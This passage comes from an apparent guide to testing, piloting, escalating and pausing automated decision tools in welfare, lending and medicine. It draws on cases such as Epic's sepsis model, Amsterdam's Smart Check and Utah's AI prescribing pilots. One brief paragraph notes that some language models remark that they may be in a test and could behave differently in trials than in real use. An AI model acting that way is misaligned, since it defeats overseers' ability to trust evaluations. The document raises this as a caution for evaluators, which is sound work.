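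Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their pass marks are starting values based on published conventions. They did not derive them from patient outcomes after deployment, and no clinical or deployment team has yet tested the framework in practice. The exact numbers matter because, on the artificial data, raising the limit from 5% to 7.5% changes the reliability verdict from a fail to a pass. The reliability test is still worth using, because it takes few resources and finds a fault that accuracy figures don't show, provided the team chooses changes that occur in its own records.

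None of the eight gates measures how well the tool finds cases. For example, a model could give every benefits claim a score between 4% and 6%, depending only on the last digit of the claimant's phone number. Its flags would never switch, it would rank claims equally badly in every group, and its average prediction would be about right if roughly 5% of claims in each group were wrong. With enough test cases, it could pass all eight gates. Bellibatlu and colleagues intend RISED as a check on whether a model is stable enough to justify a later analysis of net benefit, so the agency would still need its own gate requiring the tool to beat the income-change rule.

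## Trials under real conditions

A tool that passes its offline tests can still fail in use, because live records are messier, the mix of cases has changed, or people respond to the output in ways the testers did not expect. Organisations can look for these problems in steps, starting with a silent trial, which hides the tool's scores from the people deciding the cases. They then run a limited pilot, in which some staff see the scores and act on them. Finally, they release the tool in stages, giving it more cases or checking fewer of its outputs by hand at each stage.

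These settings would suit the benefits tool that picks claims for checking:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Length | Result that sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Faults in live data, number of flags, accuracy on current claims | One month of claims, plus time to check them | More flags than officers can handle, too many false flags in any group, or no advantage over the plain rule |
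| Limited pilot | How officers use the scores, delays and complaints | About three months in a few offices | Checks take more than ten days, or results fall well below those of the silent trial |
| Staged release | Rare errors, strain at full volume, local differences | Until each step reaches a planned number of claims | A breach of the same limits, or one serious error, returns the tool to the previous step |

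*Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), an online chapter on AI in academic medical centres, shows a similar sequence in a flow chart. A tool that fails before launch is repaired or rejected. If a live tool breaches a limit, a governance body decides whether to repair or withdraw it. But in the chart, a retrained tool returns directly to live use. Retraining can change any of the tool's outputs, so a retrained tool should at least repeat the silent trial.

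### Silent trials

According to *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a silent trial can show a hospital three things that old records may not: how many alerts the tool raises, how many are false under current record-keeping, and whether new gaps between groups have appeared. The number of alerts is the easiest to measure because nobody has to check cases by hand. If the benefits tool flagged 19% of claims in its first silent week instead of the expected 13.5%, the agency would already know that its officers couldn't keep up.

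Finding out what the tool misses takes longer. Suppose that after a month officers check all 1,350 flagged claims and a random 1,000 of the 8,650 unflagged ones. They find 400 wrong claims among the flagged ones and 12 in the sample. This suggests that the tool missed about 104 wrong claims, but the number could plausibly be from about 45 to 160, which would put its sensitivity between 71% and 90%. Checking four times as many unflagged claims would at least halve the range of missed claims.

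A silent trial can cover every claim without delaying anyone's payment, so it is the best stage for comparing groups. If a group makes up a tenth of claimants, the agency would see about 950 correct claims from it in a month of silent running, enough to measure a false-flag rate of 10% to within about two points. If the agency skipped the silent trial and released the tool on 5% of claims, it would see about 47 in a month, and the margin would be almost nine points.

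The trial is informative only if the tool scores each case when the decision would be made, with the data available then. If the agency scored claims at the end of the month, some files would already contain an officer's notes about a suspicious payslip. The tool would look better than it is because it would be using the officer's work.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a tool that performed worse than advertised is Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that sells hospital record systems, reported an AUROC of about 0.76 to 0.83. According to *Evaluation and Monitoring*, hundreds of health systems had adopted the model before outsiders published a validation of it.

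In that validation, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed two-thirds of these cases (1,709). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so even its correct alerts often added little.

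Any hospital with the software could have made the same comparison before switching on the alerts. With sepsis in about 7% of stays, roughly 3,000 stays would have included 200 cases. That is enough to measure sensitivity to within seven percentage points, so a sensitivity of 33% would have been obvious.

Kamran and colleagues, also at the University of Michigan, reported in 2024 that the model ranked patients no better than chance when they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected sepsis. Much of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors were already concerned.

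Despite the model's poor ranking, its alerts were useful in at least one hospital. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of the same model with 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when doctors saw the flag and a pharmacist got a notification, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. The setting was different, and the hospital had built a response around the alert. A trial like this one also measures what staff do with the scores, which a validation study does not.

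The Michigan figures come from the first version of the model and don't describe the current product. Epic released an overhauled version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it, so two hospitals with "the Epic model" may have different models. A good result in one is weak evidence for the other, so each hospital needs its own silent trial.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

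Amsterdam tested a welfare model more carefully than most cities do, and the model still failed its live pilot. The model, Smart Check, scored benefit applications and sent those above a cut-off of 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted it to reduce bias and the number of investigations, raise the share of investigations that ended in rejection, and get better results than the city's own staff. The city gave its code and aggregate results to journalists, who published their analysis in 2025 as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

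The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this stage worked much like a silent trial. The city measured fairness by the share of everyone in each group who was wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

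Which group fared worse depended on the measure. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of Dutch ones. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong (40% against 33%). The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and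 was better than staff at picking out applications worth investigating.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations rose, and the chance that an investigation found something barely changed from the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the model, a decision it made on its own before the investigation was published.

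Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was probably too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas staff flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction may have fitted the past cases too closely, or the applicants may have changed. The analysis describes no second consequence-free trial between the correction and the live pilot. Such a trial would have been the easiest way to find the new bias before it affected anyone.

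The pilot also lacked a comparison group. Because the model replaced the staff's screening entirely, the city couldn't tell how staff would have handled the same applications. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests several ways to keep a comparison, such as choosing at random who gets access to a system or who gets it first. Amsterdam could have sent half of its applications to the model and half to staff.

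This design takes a long time to detect a small advantage. Suppose the benefits agency splits its claims at random between the tool and the plain rule based on changes of income. Officers should find wrong claims in 29.6% of checks with the tool (400 in 1,350) and 28.1% with the rule (380 in 1,350). At 675 checks a month for each method, the agency would need about 22 months for an 80% chance of detecting that 1.5-point difference. It would do better to compare the two in the silent trial, where both can score the same claims, and use the pilot to look for larger failures such as Amsterdam's.

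### Good models, poor results with users

A silent trial leaves out the user, which matters most when the user has to supply the information and interpret the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. They asked participants what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used, such as a search engine.

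The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%, no better than the control group. Many users left important symptoms out of their messages, and some overlooked the model's correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, so they were a poor substitute for a trial with people.

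The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024 and far behind current ones. A newer model might ask better questions to draw out the missing symptoms, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's systems. The design of the trial is still useful, because a higher score on the scenarios alone wouldn't show that this problem had gone away.

Trained users can get more from a model of the same generation. A 2025 study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits to Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with a GPT-4o-based assistant, which checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinicians already knew which symptoms to record, and the clinics had worked to get them to use the warnings. The two studies involved different users and tasks, so their results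 don't conflict. An agency choosing between a tool for officers and a chatbot for claimants would need to pilot each separately.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is releasing medical AI by gradually reducing the number of outputs that doctors check. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the regulator for that field agrees. Four of the office's pilots cover prescriptions. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI have agreements to renew prescriptions written by a clinician, though August AI had not started by early October 2026. Nolla Health's system issues new prescriptions to adults for topical acne treatments.

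| Pilot | Doctors approve before sending | Doctors review afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients (later changed) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No value in the agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

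A hard stop is a condition that requires the system to block a request or pass it to a doctor. Nolla's hard stops include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18.

Two accounts of the Nolla pilot give different review requirements. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each prescription in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two independent physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second and monthly audits of at least 10% in the third. The office also says that a pilot must show its agreement rate over "hundreds of cases" before it can apply to advance, which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. A runbook for the pilot should state a single rule for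 each of these points.

Neither account explains why the first stage ends at 100 patients or the second at 500. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives no reason for its 250 and 1,000 either. These numbers may be sensible guesses at how much work physicians could take on, but one can calculate what samples of these sizes can show.

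### What 100 and 500 patients can show

A first stage of 100 cases is too small to confirm 95% agreement unless clinicians agree with every recommendation. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. If they agree with 96 of the first 100 in Utah, the 95% confidence interval runs from 90% to 98%, which is inconclusive. If the office looks only at the score, a system with a true agreement rate of 93% has about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. With 500 cases, 485 agreements would put the whole interval above 95%.

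The requirement for no missed hard stops is a weak test if few patients who should trigger one apply. Suppose 3% of applicants have a condition that should stop the system. The first 100 patients would include about three of them, and a system that missed a third of all hard stops would still catch all three about 30% of the time. To support a miss rate below 5%, the office would need about 60 hard-stop cases without a miss, or about 2,000 applicants. Invented patients would supply these cases faster. The office says independent auditors stress-test the guardrails, and these tests probably provide better evidence about hard stops than the first 100 patients can.

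If 500 patients pass without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.6%. That may be acceptable for creams and gels, but it would still allow up to 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. The later samples would be slow to reveal a new problem. If the system issued 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 20, a fault affecting 1% of prescriptions would be absent from about four in five weekly samples.

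Whether a system passes also depends on how the office counts agreement. In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician agreed in 97% of cases. The system would fail Nolla's 95% standard on the first figure but pass it on the second, and it would fail Legion's 98% standard on both. Counting agreement by either physician can only raise the rate, so the runbook must define agreement before the results arrive.

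Doctronic's pilot results also differ from its offline evidence. Before the pilot, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because renewing a long-term prescription is a different task and the company's own physicians supplied the pilot data, but the study was still a poor guide to the pilot's 91%. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that also criticised the limited evidence before launch and called for independent evaluation.

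Agreement with physicians may be too generous a measure in the Doctronic, Legion and Nolla pilots, because the physicians review the system's recommendation instead of deciding independently. A short silent trial would avoid this problem by having physicians decide each case first and the office compare their decisions with the system's afterwards.

The first stage proves little, but it protects patients because a doctor approves every renewal. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers concerns about the first stage but not the later ones. The campaign group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review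 becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Continuous review would remove most of the saving in doctors' time, so the better question is how much evidence should come before each reduction in review.

On that question, Utah has improved its rules. Doctronic's system was still in the first stage after seven months, so the pilot did not advance just because time had passed. The office has since changed the agreement to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance. The original total of 250 would have averaged little more than one prescription for each of the roughly 190 medicines on the list. By the same logic, Nolla's smaller count is easier to defend because its system treats one mild condition with a few low-risk products. But a new prescription requires a diagnosis and a renewal doesn't, so there is no obvious reason for doctors to stop approving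 each of Nolla's prescriptions after less than half as many cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the Nolla pilot must return to full physician review after a severe adverse event. Staged release is useful here because the organisation can go back to a level of checking that staff already know how to run, without closing the service. A small fall in agreement should also trigger a step back, at a set numerical threshold. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, Utah already asks applicants for healthcare pilots to propose benchmarks for moving forward and a protocol for moving back.

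### Tools built on language models

Unlike a scoring model, which gives the same score whenever it receives the same numbers, a language model can give different answers to two descriptions of the same facts. In the Oxford trial, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Test scenarios written in tidy medical prose would not reveal this weakness.

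The benefits agency's second tool, which reads applications and decides which officers should assess them, could have the same fault. During its silent trial, the team could take 300 live applications, have people rewrite each one in three ways without changing the facts, and count how often the tool chose different officers for a rewrite than for the original. Some rewrites should have spelling mistakes, missing punctuation and phrases translated from other languages, since real applications contain them. The team should also record the exact model version and instructions, because a supplier's update during the trial would mix the results of two different tools.

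Some language models also generate remarks that they may be in a test. A model that can distinguish a trial from real use may behave differently in the two, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

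## Passing single cases to a person

An organisation that puts a decision tool into live use also has to decide which cases the tool may not settle alone. Case escalation means passing one of these cases to a person. Suppose a lender's tool approves or declines 1,000 loan applications a day. The runbook might list five reasons for sending an application to an underwriter instead:

| Reason | Example | Weakness |
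|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The tool gives its own answer an 85% chance of being right | Misses confident mistakes |
| Unusual input | The applicant earns a foreign currency, or a field is empty | Someone has to define "unusual" in advance |
| Adverse outcome | The tool would decline the loan | Creates many reviews, which can become a formality |
| Vulnerable person | The applicant mentions a bereavement or serious illness | Depends on the applicant disclosing it |
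| Request or appeal | The applicant asks for a person to decide | Depends on the applicant knowing how to ask |

A tool's confidence can be high even for an application unlike any in its training data, so the lender needs a separate check for unusual inputs, such as a permitted range for each field.

Reviewing adverse outcomes protects the people with most to lose only if the reviewer reads the file. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up each successful candidate's score, profile and answers. The same manager may reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Proper reviews also take a lot of staff time. If the lender's tool declines 300 applications a day, adverse outcomes alone create 300 reviews a day.

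CDDO varies the appeal route by risk tier, from an email address at R1 to a statutory appeal and an ombudsman at R4. A department that misses more than 5% of its redress deadlines must pause the tool.

### The confidence rule

Researchers call the low-confidence rule selective prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines two measures for it. Coverage is the share of cases the tool handles, and risk is the tool's average loss on those cases, which here is its error rate. Sending more of the uncertain cases to people reduces coverage and usually reduces risk.

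Under Chow's rule (1970), a case goes to a person when a review has a lower expected cost than letting the tool decide. Suppose a wrong decision costs the lender £200, a review costs £6 in staff time, and underwriters get 4% of the cases they review wrong. If the tool has a probability *p* of being wrong, letting it decide has an expected cost of £200*p*. A review has an expected cost of £6 + 0.04 × £200, or £14. The lender should therefore refer an application when 200*p* is more than 14, or *p* is above 7%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form, in which a case is referred if the probability of the most likely answer is no higher than 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of referral as a fraction of the cost of an error (here 14/200, or 0.07).

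The next table uses invented figures for the lender's 1,000 daily applications.

| Refer when the chance of error is above | Cases referred | Coverage | Tool's error rate on the rest | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 0 | 100% | 5.3% | £10,640 |
| 12% | 120 | 88% | 2.6% | £6,320 |
| 7% | 180 | 82% | 2.2% | £6,080 |
| 2% | 500 | 50% | 1.0% | £8,000 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 0% | – | £14,000 |

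The tool's error rate keeps falling as it handles fewer cases, but the total cost is lowest when the tool passes an underwriter only the cases where its chance of error is above 7%. Between 4% and 7%, an underwriter is more likely to be right than the tool, but the improvement is worth less than the £6 of staff time. Below 4%, the tool is more likely to be right.

The underwriters' 4% error rate has to come from referred cases, because these are harder and a rate based on ordinary applications would probably be too low. If underwriters get 10% of referred cases wrong, a review costs £26 and the cut-off rises to 13%.

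The rule also needs calibrated confidence. If the tool reports a 5% chance of error when the true figure is 10%, it keeps applications that cost £20 each to leave alone but only £14 to review. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison from *READY or Not* in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. At the lender, the difference would add 96 reviews a day.

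### Reviewer capacity

Suppose the lender has six underwriters who can each review 20 applications a day, or 120 in total. The 7% rule sends them 180 a day, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. After 20 working days, 1,200 applicants are waiting and the backlog is ten days' work.

The lender could raise the cut-off to 12%, which costs £240 a day more than the 7% rule would with enough staff. It could also hire three more underwriters, who would pay for themselves on these figures because the £6 already covers their time. The worst choice is to let six people rush through 180 files. If each review took a third less time but the error rate rose from 4% to 10%, the daily cost would be about £7,900. Leaving the extra 60 cases to the tool would be cheaper. None of these totals includes the cost of the delay to applicants.

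*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to choose a referral rule. An organisation can minimise total cost, as Chow's rule does; maximise coverage, the share of cases the tool handles, while keeping the error rate below a limit; or minimise errors while keeping coverage at or above a required level. A lender that can't hire has to use the third, with a required coverage of 88%.

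Standard methods for learning which cases to refer often ignore this constraint, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), which presents a method that assigns cases to people within their capacity. The runbook should therefore list the expected number of referrals for each reason, the number staff can review, the longest acceptable wait and what to change when the wait reaches that limit. CDDO's pause triggers cover missed deadlines for redress but not reviewers' workload.

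The main example in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) is online fraud detection, where analysts review only the small share of purchases, perhaps 5%, for which the model's confidence is lowest. These reviews can't show how often the model is wrong when its confidence is high. The lender should reserve a few reviews a day for randomly chosen applications that the tool would otherwise decide without human review.

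### Confidence within groups

A tool's confidence can be accurate overall but too high for one group. Suppose a tool reports a 5% chance of error for each of 500 applications and gets 25 wrong, which matches the reported rate. If 50 of the applicants recently moved to the country and the tool was wrong about five of them, its error rate for that group was 10%, and under the 7% rule an underwriter should have seen all 50 applications.

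Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models that answer only the cases they are most confident about, using five sets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five when the models answered fewer cases, but the worst-served group often gained little. On a task about pairs of sentences, restricting a model to its most confident half of cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the model answered fewer cases, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

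The cause is often a shortcut in the training data. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It can then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, including people who haven't been treated yet. A rule that refers only low-confidence cases to a person would leave those patients to the model. The models in the study are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools, but newer models can learn shortcuts too. Jones and colleagues found that referral helped every group when they first trained the models to perform about equally well across groups. This training requires knowing each person's group.

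*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that referral can widen existing gaps when a tool's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, as it often is. These groups may also wait longer, because more of their cases are referred. The lender should therefore record, for each group, the share of applications referred, the waiting time and the error rate on the cases the tool decides.

### What conformal methods guarantee

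Conformal methods are another way to decide when to refer a case. They replace a single answer with a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. They suit the benefits agency's second tool, which chooses which benefit officers should assess an application for.

The agency would first take 999 recent applications with known answers that the developers did not use for training. For each one, it records one minus the probability the tool gave to the right benefit, so a high number means the tool was badly wrong. To get 95% sets, it sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 950th. If that is 0.8, the tool's set for a new application contains every benefit with a probability of at least 0.2. If the set contains exactly one benefit, the tool routes the application. Otherwise an officer chooses. *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification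 in semi-supervised learning* (2015) connects this method to Chow's approach, whose best rule can also be written as such sets.

The guarantee is that at least 95% of sets will contain the right benefit on average, even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated. It assumes that new applications come from the same mix as the 999, so a change in benefit rules or in who applies could break it.

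The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the applications the tool settles alone. Suppose 800 of the next 1,000 sets contain one benefit and 200 contain several. The method allows about 50 misses in total. If all of them were among the 800, the error rate for those applications would be 6.25%. The misses could also all fall on one group of claimants. The agency can get a separate guarantee for each group by repeating the calculation within it, if it has enough cases from every group. It should still measure the error rate on single-benefit sets directly.

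### Whether reviewers catch errors

The lender's calculation assumes that underwriters are wrong 4% of the time whatever the tool recommends. Experiments give good reason to doubt that.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out both characteristics.

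The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from the fair model, advice from the generic model or no advice. They warned participants with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but participants were as likely to follow its advice as the fair model's. Participants tended to favour women without advice, showed no such preference with the fair model and were biased against women with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians.

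Participants often went against the model's recommendations, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model graded that applicant two points higher. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Oversight therefore failed both because people ignored much of the useful advice and because the discriminatory advice still affected their choices. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model and said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The task was artificial and payments averaged only about €4 to €6, so the size of the effects may differ at a real bank. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming that a warned professional will filter out a biased recommendation.

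Doctors in another experiment relied too much on bad advice. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

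The doctors who received altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), so training alone did not protect doctors from the flawed advice. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The altered advice was also wrong half the time, which is true of few live tools.

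Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

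*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a better result from a trial with pathologists. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its mistake. The model's errors occurred naturally, whereas researchers planted the errors in the other two medical studies. Pathologists may also find this model's errors easier to spot. An organisation can't assume its own staff will catch errors at the rate found in any of these studies.

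### Green's critique

Human review remains the usual safeguard in public policy. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds it throughout current American proposals for AI in government. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. The promise of a reviewer also makes a flawed tool seem acceptable, so agencies and vendors can adopt it without fixing it and blame the reviewer when it fails. Appeals have a similar problem, since they leave the person harmed to find and prove the mistake.

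Green proposes that institutions oversee the tool before anyone asks individuals to oversee its outputs. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency adopts the tool. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, reached the compatible conclusion that an organisation should not rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm.

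The critique is most convincing when an organisation offers human review as a reason to accept a poor test result. If the lender's tool fails its pass mark for declined applicants from one group, and the lender responds that an underwriter checks every refusal, it needs to test whether those checks correct the tool's mistakes. Green's argument is weaker against referral itself, since a tool that refers nobody leaves all its mistakes uncorrected. But the reviewer must still improve on the tool's decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors who used AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone. A lender should therefore compare three error rates on referred cases: the tool's, the underwriters' without the tool's answer, and the underwriters' with it.

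### Tests of reviewers

Airports have long tested whether screeners notice rare prohibited items by using software that adds images of them to X-rays of real luggage and records the screeners' responses. The lender could test its reviewers in the same way, by planting applications on which the tool's recommendation is wrong. Each planted application needs a hidden marker that stops it from producing a real loan or refusal.

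Of the available checks, planted cases give the most direct evidence, because the lender knows the right answer. One planted file per underwriter per day would use 5% of the team's capacity and produce 20 results per person in a month. If someone catches 16 of 20, the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%, too wide to judge that person fairly. Ten months of results at the same catch rate would narrow it to between 74% and 85%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends combining data before judging individuals, and using a large library of items representative of what screeners have to find. If the lender plants only obvious mistakes, it will overestimate how many real ones its staff catch.

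Override rates are easier to collect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing them with the tool's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing it. If the tool is wrong on 20% of referred applications and an underwriter overrides it on 2%, the underwriter can't be catching more than a tenth of the errors. But an override rate of 20% wouldn't show that the underwriter is catching them all, because some of the overrides may be on the wrong cases. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the quality of overrides and at whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. The lender could have a second underwriter decide a sample of overridden and accepted cases without seeing the first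 decision.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. An underwriter who reviews 20 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 22 minutes for each, and one who reviews 30 has 15. If reading the documents in a file takes 18 minutes, the underwriter with 30 files must be leaving some of them unread. Measuring time can reveal inadequate reviews like these, but a long review doesn't prove that the reviewer thought carefully.

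The last proposal is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the tool's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this order with 46 doctors who answered questions about skin conditions. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the doctors saw the AI's answer and sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 92% of cases if none of the AI's citations seemed to support its answer, but in only 35% if at least one did. The 35% figure comes from just 23 decisions.

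People who decide first can therefore still be swayed by bad advice. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so they couldn't measure the benefit of the order. *AI Consilium* summarises a trial in which doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The stronger reason to record a decision first is that the organisation can then count how often people change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show the changes from right to wrong. This order requires reviewers to work through every case in full, so the lender might use it for planted cases and a random sample of the rest.

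Changing what reviewers see may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two signals together, so it can't show which one helped. A green light on a wrong answer could make a reviewer less careful, so the lender would need to include such cases among its planted files.

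The error rate from these tests should replace the 4% assumed in the referral rule. If underwriters who see the tool's answer get 20% of referred applications wrong and each review costs £46, referral pays only when the tool's chance of error is above 23%. The tool should then decide most of the applications that the 7% rule would have sent to a person, and it has to pass its gates without assuming that human review will correct its errors.

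## Pausing, withdrawing and reporting a live tool

A tool that passed every gate can still get worse after launch, because the cases change, the supplier alters the model or staff start using it differently. A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which the organisation must suspend the tool. Without one, the people who launched the tool usually decide whether to stop it, and they can keep delaying the decision to wait for more data.

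The benefits agency's second tool, which chooses the officers to assess an application, is a good test of such triggers. Suppose it handles 2,000 applications a week, has a true accuracy of 94% and must stay above the R3 floor of 92%.

### The UK triggers

In the British operating model, a result below a floor is only one reason to pause a tool. CDDO adds a separate trigger for each of nine categories of risk:

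| Risk category | The department must pause the tool when |
|---|---|
| Financial | Costs run at more than 1.5 times the business case |
| Legal | A privacy or equality assessment has an unresolved finding above "low" |
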